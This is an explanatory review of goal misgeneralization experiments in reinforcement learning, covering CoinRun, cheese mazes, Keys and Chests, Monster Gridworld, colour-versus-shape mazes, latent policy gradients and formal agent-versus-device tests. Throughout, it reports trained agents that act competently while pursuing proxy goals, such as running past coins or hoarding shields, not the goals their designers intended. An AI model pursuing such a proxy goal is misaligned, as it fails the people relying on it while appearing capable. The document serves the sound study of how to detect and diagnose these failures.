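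Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes rarely saw a grid without them. In the longer test, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

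The agents trained on short episodes could still dodge monsters and collect both apples and shields at test time. Their proxy goal was a preference for shields over apples, which made sense while monsters were around. The rules and layout were the same in training and test, but the test episode lasted longer, and the agents created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying the monsters.

Many goals fit the short training episodes, from preferring shields only while monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring them. The agents trained on short episodes ended up between these two. In the test, they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they did not ignore the apples.

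The agents also had some information that could have corrected them, since they earned points for eating apples during training and never for picking up a shield. This did not rule out the proxy, because a policy that overvalued shields still did well in 25 steps. For each episode length, Shah and colleagues used ten training seeds, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the other eight, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the result.

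### Did the agent fail to recognise the coin?

The CoinRun result has another possible explanation, which Langosco and colleagues hint at when they write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. The agent may pursue coins, but its network may recognise a coin partly by the wall next to it. It would then fail to recognise a coin in the middle of the level and run past it. It would continue to the right, where coins had always been, and stay at the wall. An agent with the goal "move right" would behave the same way.

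On this reading, the fault would be partly perceptual. It still wouldn't be a perceptual distractor failure, because no irrelevant input disrupts the agent's play and the agent still acts competently.

Some evidence suggests that the surroundings affect how a CoinRun network detects coins. Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their network that appeared to respond to coins. In one case, the network misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin when it happened to be next to a wall. jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis with coins in random places and found no feature that detected coins regardless of context. Some features responded to coins together with saws, and others to coins together with coloured ground. The coin also generally stopped raising the critic's estimate of future reward.

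Jacob Hilton replied that this drop could have two causes. The coin feature might respond less strongly to a moved coin, which would be a failure of recognition. Or it might respond as before but have less influence on the estimate, which would fit a misgeneralized goal better. He thought both were probably involved. He also pointed out that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun, so the test pictures differed more from its training pictures than jbkjr and Langosco had realised.

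The behavioural results rule out some explanations. The agent could still see and move, since it avoided enemies and obstacles. It also wasn't seeking coins that it could recognise anywhere, since it often passed them. But an agent that seeks coins and recognises them only when they are by the wall would behave much like an agent that seeks the end of the level. The agent in the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* scored almost the same with the coin invisible, which confirmed that a moved coin hardly influenced its play, but not why.

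The cheese maze leaves the same uncertainty, because the agent had never seen cheese outside the corner. The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues removes part of it. Their agent receives a grid of yes-or-no entries instead of a picture, so colours, textures and lighting cannot hide the cheese, and the agent still went to the corner. But its network may never have learned to use the entries that mark cheese elsewhere, because those entries never changed while the cheese was always in the corner. The weight on the background pixel in the corridor example went uncorrected for the same reason.

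The experiments in Keys and Chests and in Monster Gridworld are better evidence that a goal can misgeneralize while perception works. Their agents encountered all the relevant objects throughout training and earned reward from chests or apples. The experimenters changed only the proportions of the objects or the length of the episode. Failure to recognise a chest would not explain why an agent collects more keys than it can use. In Monster Gridworld, the agent receives a labelled grid, so it doesn't have to distinguish apples from shields by sight.

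If the CoinRun agent failed to recognise moved coins, whether it counted as misgeneralizing would depend on the definition. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act capably, appear to pursue a different goal and earn little reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. It provisionally counts an agent as capable of a task if the agent would perform well after a little further training, compared with the amount needed to learn the task from scratch. By this definition, an agent that needed extensive training to recognise moved coins would have a capability failure.

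An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that the CoinRun agent needs relatively little further training to pursue the coin more reliably. They let an agent compare the unfamiliar levels with its training levels and infer two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person only had to choose the correct one. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, a two-thousandth of the original training, the agent collected the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 59% for the standard agent. It also turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had kept jumping against the wall. Because it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, the experiment doesn't show that the standard agent could already recognise moved coins. But if the standard agent couldn't recognise them, brief training could repair at least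 part of that fault.

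## Does an agent follow colour or shape, and can this be predicted?

The coin and the cheese were always in the same place during training, so the agents could learn location as a proxy. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment that removed this proxy. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. In the test, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also placed at random, so the agent could go to the object that matched its old target's colour or the one that matched its shape.

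The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

The training reward doesn't determine whether this was a mistake, because the agent received it for reaching yellow lines and neither test object is a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore count the result as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines and not gems. The experiment is mainly useful for studying which of two features an agent will follow when they always occurred together in training but later appear separately.

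### Objects too small to see

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the original maze. The game draws each picture at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. A maze can be up to 25 squares wide, and at that size each square shrinks to two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that stayed visible were reduced to between one and four coloured pixels.

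This flaw could make an agent without any preference appear to have one. Suppose an agent walks to the object it sees when only one is visible, and is equally likely to reach either one first when it sees both or neither. If the objects disappear independently, the agent sees only the gem in 40% of levels, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. It therefore reaches the gem first in 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% of levels. An experimenter who didn't know about the missing lines would conclude that it preferred the gem by almost two to one.

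The same rough calculation suggests that the flaw doesn't explain the whole result. An agent that responded only to yellow would reach the gem in the 80% of levels where the gem is visible and in half of the others, or 90% in total, close to the observed 89%. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent might also have learned a way to find targets it couldn't see, such as following the left-hand wall. They consider the original evidence relatively weak.

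Even if the agent really preferred yellow, we could learn little about shape from this maze, because a diagonal line of a few pixels hardly has a shape. The colours were also not fully controlled. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

### A hundred agents in a simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game to remove these problems. Every maze is five squares wide, so the agent can see the shapes. The objects have pure colours. The mazes have no dead ends, so neither object can block the way to the other. Reaching either object ends the test episode. Training an agent takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they were able to train more than 1,000 agents.

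Each agent played 1,000 unseen levels, and two numbers were recorded: how often it reached a given object first, which measures its preference, and how long its episodes lasted. A trained agent needs 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent that moves at random needs 96. Plotting preference against episode length therefore separates an agent's goal from its competence. Two agents with short episodes and opposite preferences are both competent but have different goals, while an agent with long episodes is no longer competent.

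A competent agent sometimes accidentally steps on the object it does not prefer. When one of two objects was made invisible, agents still stepped on it first about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference.

They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. The agents differed only in their training seed, which determined both the initial weights and the training levels. In the test with a red line and a yellow gem, most agents remained competent and strongly preferred the gem. This reproduced the 2022 result with objects that the agents could see. Several agents were just as competent but had no preference.

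The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had been following colour in general, they should have chosen the yellow gem over a line of any other colour.

### Three colour channels

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how a computer stores colour. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. On a black background, the objects therefore appear in the channels as follows:

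| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

During training, an agent can find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Suppose it learns to use only the green channel. Given a red line and a yellow gem, only the gem appears in that channel, so the agent goes to the gem and seems to follow colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, both appear, but the line looks exactly like the training target in that channel, so the agent goes to the line and seems to follow shape. An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite in both tests.

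To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. This suggests that the textures, whose colours are unevenly distributed among the channels, had caused most of the earlier agents to treat red and green lines differently. When the new agents chose between a red line and a green one, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as if they used both channels.

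If the channel explains the agents' choices, those that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In general they did. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second across agents (R² = 0.56), though Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the gem, which a single channel wouldn't explain. The researchers suggest it may have learned the shape as well as a weaker preference for green.

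In another experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the target appears in only one colour channel. They expected these agents to generalize alike, since there was no choice of channel. But in a test with a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

One possible explanation, which they did not test, is the weakness seen in the corridor example, where training never corrected the weight on a background pixel that was always black. A red line leaves the green channel empty, so the network gets little information in training about how to respond to a line there. A yellow line appears in the green channel, and leftover random weights might make one agent more likely to approach it and another less likely.

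Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their findings may apply only to toy problems. Real images rarely contain pure colours, and the simplified maze they used may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. They expect more complex visual agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

### What changing the training seed can do

Langosco and colleagues reported that each of their agents' failures was consistent across several training seeds. The later results don't contradict this, since most of the 100 agents trained with textures preferred the gem to the red line. Their differences became clear only when the line was green. Repeating one test with more seeds can therefore miss differences that another test would reveal.

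Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer differences by training 512 agents, again varying only the seed, to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Some agents behaved very unusually:

- One agent, number 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly competent. No other agent did this.
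- Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly preferred purple lines.
- Two agents didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.
- One was highly competent in every test and had no colour preference.

The researchers found these agents by searching through many measurements, so it is unsurprising that some looked odd. But agent 439's preference is unlikely to be a fluke of the test, because the agent faced each pair of objects in 1,000 levels.

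A single case among 512 gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are. If the true rate is one in 512, an experiment with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including one. At that rate, an experimenter would need to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Predicting an agent's choices from its other choices

In May 2026, Brown and Young, whose experiments showed that early targets can shape later learning, used 298 agents to test whether an agent's preferences can be predicted despite the large effects that training seeds can have. Each agent trained in one or two stages of 3 million steps, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Some mazes also contained an unrewarded object.

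The tests used 24 objects, which combined four colours with six shapes, including two that the agents had never seen in training. Each of the 276 possible pairs of objects made up one test environment. Every agent played 100 episodes in each environment, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They first asked whether each agent's choices were coherent. They call an agent's preferences coherent if every object can have a score such that the difference between two scores gives the probability of choosing one object over the other:

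P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This rule links an agent's choices between different pairs of objects. If an agent chooses A over B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1), and B over C equally often, then under the rule it must choose A over C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Training did not encourage this consistency, because it never rewarded the agents for choosing between unfamiliar objects.

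For each agent, Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the predicted pairs that weren't near-ties, the scores correctly identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. The agents therefore weren't acting erratically in the new mazes. However, this figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted an agent's choices before training it.

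An agent's average preferences may also fail to explain its individual choices, even when they are coherent. Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice of goal was often inexplicable. They proposed that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. If so, an agent that chooses crosses 70% of the time may choose them consistently in certain layouts, and the average would not show which ones.

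### Shape usually outweighs colour

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Agents trained on a single target usually valued its shape more than its colour. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Not every agent preferred shape to colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The preference for shape is therefore an average, and a given agent's preference depends on which shape and colour it trained on.

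These scores also show that early targets have a lasting influence. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses.

### Predicting choices from training

Brown and Young developed latent policy gradients, a method that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It represents the agent by ten numbers, instead of the 4.8 million weights of its network, and simulates how training would change them.

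The method first gives every object a value, v:

v = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each of the object's two features and a 0 for the rest. The list w holds the ten numbers that represent the agent. S is a 10 by 10 grid of numbers, shared by all agents, that determines how strongly training affects each feature and how much training on one feature changes the value of another.

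If a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a first is:

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b))

The 1 in the denominator represents the possibility that the agent reaches neither object. Raising an object's value makes the agent more likely to choose it.

The method then simulates each stage of training by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its target. A second term, weighted by a number τ, rewards some randomness, which keeps the target's value from growing without limit. In a stage without an unrewarded object, the value settles at 1/τ. Brown and Young fitted τ at about 0.70, which gives a value of about 1.43. An agent alone with its target would then reach it about 81% of the time, according to the formula.

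The result of such a stage is approximately:

w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) · Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

The formula projects w onto a hyperplane, the flat surface formed by all settings of w that give the target the value 1/τ. This moves w to the nearest point on that surface, so w changes as little as possible and the simulated agent keeps most of its earlier preferences.

As a simplified example, suppose that training on one feature never changes the value of another. Each feature then has a single strength, and when training raises a target's value, its two features share the increase in proportion to their strengths. Brown and Young's fitted strengths are roughly 9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. Suppose also that every feature starts at 0 and the target's final value is 1.5.

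After training on a red cross, the cross has received two thirds of the increase and red one third, so their values are 1.0 and 0.5. After training on a red diamond instead, red has a value of 0.84 and the diamond 0.66.

Now suppose that the agent trained on the red diamond goes on to train on a red cross. The red cross already has a value of 0.84 because it is red, so its value has to rise by only 0.66. The cross receives two thirds of this, or 0.44, and red receives the rest. The diamond keeps its value because it isn't part of the new target. The table also shows the result of the opposite order:

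| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.84 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.06 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

These values lead to different choices. The agent trained only on the red cross follows shape. When offered a blue cross and a red diamond, it reaches the cross first 51% of the time and the diamond first 31%. The agent trained only on the red diamond follows colour. When offered a red cross and a blue diamond, it reaches the cross first 44% of the time and the diamond first 37%. The agent trained on the red diamond and then on the red cross still prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross, by 43% to 35%, even though it was trained on the cross more recently.

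### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young fitted the method to all 298 agents. With near-ties again excluded, its predictions of which object an agent would choose more often were correct in 87.71% of cases. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is probably fairer to compare with the 89.73%, which also concerns a choice between two objects. The method's predictions therefore miss some of what makes an agent's preferences coherent.

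They also calculated a loss, which measures the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies:

| Method of prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| Considering only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Considering both stages but ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Adding up feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

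The last row gives a lower limit on the loss of any method that, like latent policy gradients, adds up the values of an object's features. Latent policy gradients close 89% of the gap between predicting equal chances and this limit. Ignoring earlier training raises the loss considerably. The order of the stages matters much less on average, though it can have a large effect when two targets share a feature.

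The method also worked on training histories that it hadn't been fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it to three quarters of the histories and tested it on the rest, the loss was still only 0.153. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for giving each option an equal chance. This evidence all comes from a single type of maze, network and training algorithm.

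### Why do the studies disagree about colour and shape?

Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, citing two studies of image recognition. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported a preference for shape in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that simple networks can develop this preference from relatively few categories and examples.

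Other studies suggest that this is not a fixed property of convolutional networks. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent with a convolutional network to respond to single words in a simulated room. The agent saw two objects and earned a reward for bumping into the one that matched the word. Some words named colours and others named shapes. A nonsense word such as "dax" always referred to the same kind of object, for example a black pencil. The researchers then gave the agent the word "dax" and a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork.

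After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, the agent tended to match colour. It developed a notable preference for shape only when it learned 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour may be easier to learn because the pixels contain it directly, while the network has to compute shape. They attribute the preference for shape in ImageNet networks to the training data, which has many more categories based on shape than on colour.

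In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), colour also prevailed in image classifiers trained on pictures where colour and shape each predicted the correct label perfectly. The researchers could recover an object's colour almost perfectly from the activity inside a trained network called AlexNet, but its shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training.

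Training on a red cross doesn't favour colour or shape either, so the balance of the training data cannot explain why Brown and Young's agents usually preferred shape. No experiment has isolated the cause, but the studies differ in ways that might explain it.

Whether agents appear to follow colour or shape probably depends on the objects tested. In Brown and Young's fitted strengths, red and blue are weaker than a cross, a plus sign or a ring but stronger than a diamond, so an experimenter who tested only diamonds might conclude that agents follow colour. Their shapes didn't include the diagonal line or the gem from the earlier mazes, so their results don't show whether agents should follow either one over yellow or red.

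Image size may explain part of the difference from the 2022 maze. Brown and Young's agents saw each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels, while the original line and gem were often only a few pixels in total. Image size is less likely to explain the difference from the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where each square was about 13 pixels wide.

The brightness of the floor may matter as well. On a black floor, a red line and a green line appear in different colour channels, so an agent that relies on one channel cannot recognize the same shape in both colours. Brown and Young's mazes can contain black objects, so their floor must be lighter than black. If it is white, every coloured object appears dark in the channels that its colour lacks. A red cross and a blue cross would look identical in the green channel, making it easier for an agent to apply a preference for crosses to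 both colours. Training the same agents on black and white floors would test this explanation.

Langosco and colleagues also used a deeper network than Brown and Young. The choice of network affects which visual details an agent learns from, as Song and colleagues found with irrelevant scenery.

### One seed per agent

Brown and Young trained each of their 298 agents with a single seed. They argue that the large number of related training histories partly makes up for this. For example, three of the single-target agents learned to reach a cross, each in a different colour. If a feature is strong in all three, one unusual seed is unlikely to be the cause.

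Their results give this argument some support. The method predicted agents' choices almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting as on those included, which would be unlikely if seeds had determined most preferences in these mazes. But many of the agents were not independent. For instance, Brown and Young made eight copies of each of 12 single-stage agents and gave each copy a different target in the second stage, so any quirk from the original agent's seed could have carried over to its copies. General patterns, such as the strength of the cross, are still fairly secure because they are based on several first-stage agents.

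Findings about individual agents are less certain. The agent that preferred red to diamonds might have behaved differently with another seed, although the fitted strengths are consistent with that preference. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* found that the strength of the preference for shape varied greatly between networks that differed only in their seeds.

Brown and Young's colours might produce less of this variation, because red, blue and green each use one channel, while yellow uses two. But the agents trained on a red line also had a single-channel target, and they still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Training many agents with the same history and comparing their choices would show how much the seed matters in the newer mazes.

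Until then, the method's predictions are best read as describing a typical agent with a given history. The method assigns one set of preferences to each history, so it would make the same prediction for all 512 agents trained on the white line, including the one that preferred the gem. A forecast of the harm a particular agent might do would have to allow for such exceptions.

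## How can an experiment tell the two failures apart by behaviour?

An agent that earns no reward in a new level may have failed to act competently, or it may have competently pursued the wrong goal. To find out which, an experimenter has to measure three things separately: how well the agent achieves the intended goal, how well it achieves the suspected proxy goal, and how competently it acts in general. A low score on the intended goal with a high score on the proxy suggests goal misgeneralization, while low scores on all three suggest a capability failure.

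### Levels in which the two goals conflict

The comparison works only in distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal reduces the agent's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that achieves the proxy goal as well as possible in that level scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal.

The words "at least one" mean that an agent pursuing the proxy can still get a perfect score on some distinguishing levels. In their cheese maze, reaching the cheese ends the episode, and sometimes the only route to the corner runs through the cheese. No policy can then reach the corner, so all policies are equally good at the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though an agent heading for the corner would run into the cheese and get a perfect score. In other mazes, walls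 cut the cheese off and no agent can score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used the scores of agents trained entirely with randomly placed cheese, rather than a perfect score, as the realistic maximum.

In the cheese maze, the agent scored a point on the proxy the first time it reached the corner. The proxy was harder to score in Keys and Chests because an agent needs some keys to open any chests. The measure there was the average number of keys the agent was carrying. There were only three chests, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

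They also tested individual agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. Some agents found the cheese when it was in some parts of the maze but missed it in others, which an average over random mazes would have hidden.

A diagnosis is uncertain unless the experiment measures how well the agent achieves the proxy goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case of goal misgeneralization in which an agent must cross a small grid containing lava. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. When either moves, the agent gets stuck. If it gets stuck in the top right corner, it may be pursuing its old destination, but if it gets stuck halfway, it has more likely lost its competence, which would be unsurprising after training on a single layout. Counting how often the agent reaches the old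 corner would distinguish the two failures.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies this kind of scoring to robots that follow written instructions. The researchers change which object the instruction names while several objects stay within reach. They count separately how often the robot completes the task with the newly named object and how often it does so with the original one. A robot that successfully picks up the original object has shown the skill the task requires but has not followed the instruction.

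### Counting outcomes in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was in a random place during training. They counted two outcomes:

- **Capability failure:** the agent dies or gets stuck, and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

One experiment counted capability failures in the training environments, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization in levels with randomly placed coins, so the two rates come from different sets of episodes. Suppose an agent plays 100 levels with moved coins, collects the coin in 30, reaches the end without it in 45 and dies in 25. This method would report the 45 but not the 25 deaths. It would instead report the death rate from the training levels, which might be close to zero.

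The omission probably matters little in CoinRun, because only the coin moves and an agent that reaches the end has shown that it can cross the level. It would matter more if the scenery also changed, because deaths in the new levels would then be the main sign of a perceptual failure.

A second difficulty is that an agent can pick up a coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy would touch the coin if it treated the coin as invisible, which gives the rate of goal misgeneralization to expect from an agent that ignores the coin. Even the agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin misgeneralized less often than this baseline. They may have responded to the coin a little, or they may have died or got stuck more often before reaching the end. The published counts don't show which, because they leave out deaths in the levels with moved coins.

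The invisible-coin test in *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, is not directly comparable with the original experiment because it measured coins collected rather than whether agents reached the end of the level. Its agents also had memory, which the original agents lacked.

Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, the crude program that keeps moving right at random. One of the original researchers confirmed to them that the baselines differed, so the percentages from the two papers shouldn't be compared. The invisible coin is the better control because hiding the coin from the trained agent keeps its skill the same, whereas a crude program differs from the agent in skill as well as in its response to coins. Any extra coins the agent collects when it can see them must then come from its response to seeing them.

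### A goal or a simple rule?

Counting outcomes requires the experimenter to guess the proxy in advance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a more general test, which compares two explanations of everything the agent did. The test builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their apparent goals. The paper uses "device" to mean a rule that maps inputs directly to actions, and "agent" to mean a system best described by what it is trying to achieve.

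Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this distinction. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what happened in an episode. Its probability under each explanation is:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum is over possible reward functions R. Each term is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory, multiplied by η_agt(R), the prior probability of R. The second sum has the same form, but is over possible rules d.

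By their definition, a policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. If the reward is low but p_dev(τ) is greater on average, the failure is one of capability. The definition requires low reward because a policy that reliably achieves the intended goal also looks goal-directed.

For example, suppose a system moves on a grid with 100 possible goals, all equally likely beforehand. It takes 20 steps, and each is the only move that brings it closer to one particular goal. If it makes mistakes at a rate ε, the probability of 20 correct moves is (1 − ε)²⁰. Orseau and colleagues average this over all error rates from 0 to 1, which gives 1/21. Multiplying by the goal's prior probability of 1/100 gives 1/2,100.

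Their devices choose an action from two pieces of information: what is in the cell ahead and which way the system last moved. Suppose the 20 steps all go straight across empty cells. The rule "if the way is clear, keep going" explains this perfectly. Under their formula, the probability of taking the same one of four actions n times in the same situation, averaged over all rules, is

6 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)),

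or 1/1,771 for 20 steps. The rule is thus a slightly better explanation than the goal, so walking in a straight line is poor evidence that a system is pursuing anything.

Suppose the route has six turns. The system was last moving right in ten of the steps and last moving up in the other ten. In each case it carries on seven times and turns to the other direction three times. The cell ahead is always empty, so nothing the device observes indicates when to turn. The probability of the route under the device explanation falls to about one in 1.2 billion, while the goal explains the route as well as before. A test for goal misgeneralization should therefore use levels in which reaching the proxy requires turns that a simple rule could not produce.

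Orseau and colleagues demonstrated their method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. They reported negative log-likelihoods, which are probabilities converted to a scale on which a lower number means a better explanation:

| Behaviour | As an agent | As a device | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 | Agent |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 72.04 | 83.53 | Agent |
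| Running in circles | 37.48 | 18.01 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 45.55 | 20.09 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 144.11 | 141.64 | Device |

The method classifies a system by what is needed to explain its behaviour, not by its skill. The system that wasted 30 steps still counts as an agent because its route is hard to explain without the balloon. The system that follows the walls moves around without trouble, but it counts as a device because one short rule explains everything it does.

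### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They didn't train any agents for this. Instead, they scripted four kinds of trajectory to imitate different policies:

- In distribution, the policy takes the shortest path to the goal in its usual place.
- With a misgeneralized goal, it takes the shortest path to the usual place although the goal has moved.
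- After a capability failure, it starts in an unfamiliar place and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the one path it has memorised, which it then follows.
- The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is.

The possible goals included every accessible square. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods and the resulting probability that the trajectory came from an agent in the sense of Orseau and colleagues:

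| Trajectory | As an agent | As a device | Published probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralized goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the other two by Bayes' rule. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, and L stands for the negative log-likelihood, then:

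P(agent | τ) = p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev) = 1 / (1 + exp(L_agt − L_dev))

For the misgeneralized goal, L_agt − L_dev is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9, and exp(−15.9) is about 0.00000012. The probability of an agent is therefore about 0.9999999, truncated to 0.9999 in the published table.

For the capability failure, the difference is 72 − 69 = 3, and exp(3) is about 20.1, so the probability is 1/21.1, or 0.047. The published probability is 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of 2.63. Rounding can explain the gap. If the two likelihoods were rounded to whole numbers, the true difference could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and the probability between 0.119 and 0.018.

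The figure of 69 is what random guessing would give, since each of 50 random moves has a probability of 1/4 and 50 · ln 4 is 69.3. The device explanation therefore does no better than guessing every move. It is preferred only because the goal explanation does slightly worse, so the result is weak evidence that the broken policy follows any particular rule.

The misgeneralizing and robust policies both look almost certainly goal-directed and can be distinguished only by their reward. The same calculation can identify which goal a policy is pursuing, because the probability of each goal given the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R). An experimenter can therefore discover a proxy without singling it out beforehand, as long as it is among the goals considered.

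The test shows that the definition sorts clear, scripted cases correctly, but it is much harder to apply to a complex game. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior probabilities for goals are generally difficult to choose and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible. In CoinRun, they relied on outcome counts.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a graded measure rather than a choice between two categories. It compares how well a goal predicts a system's actions with how well random guessing does. For a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side, the measure is 0 if the mouse moves at random, 0.19 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always does. An experimenter could calculate the measure for both the intended goal and the proxy, but would also have to check whether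 the mouse moves toward the cheese or away from it, because a mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural measures of this kind are too permissive unless carefully qualified.

### Must the agent be able to achieve the intended goal?

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues add to the definition by Langosco and colleagues by requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that brief tuning would be enough for it to succeed. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. A capable model's goal has misgeneralized if its behaviour in the new setting is consistent with another goal but not with the intended one. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to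 pursue it.

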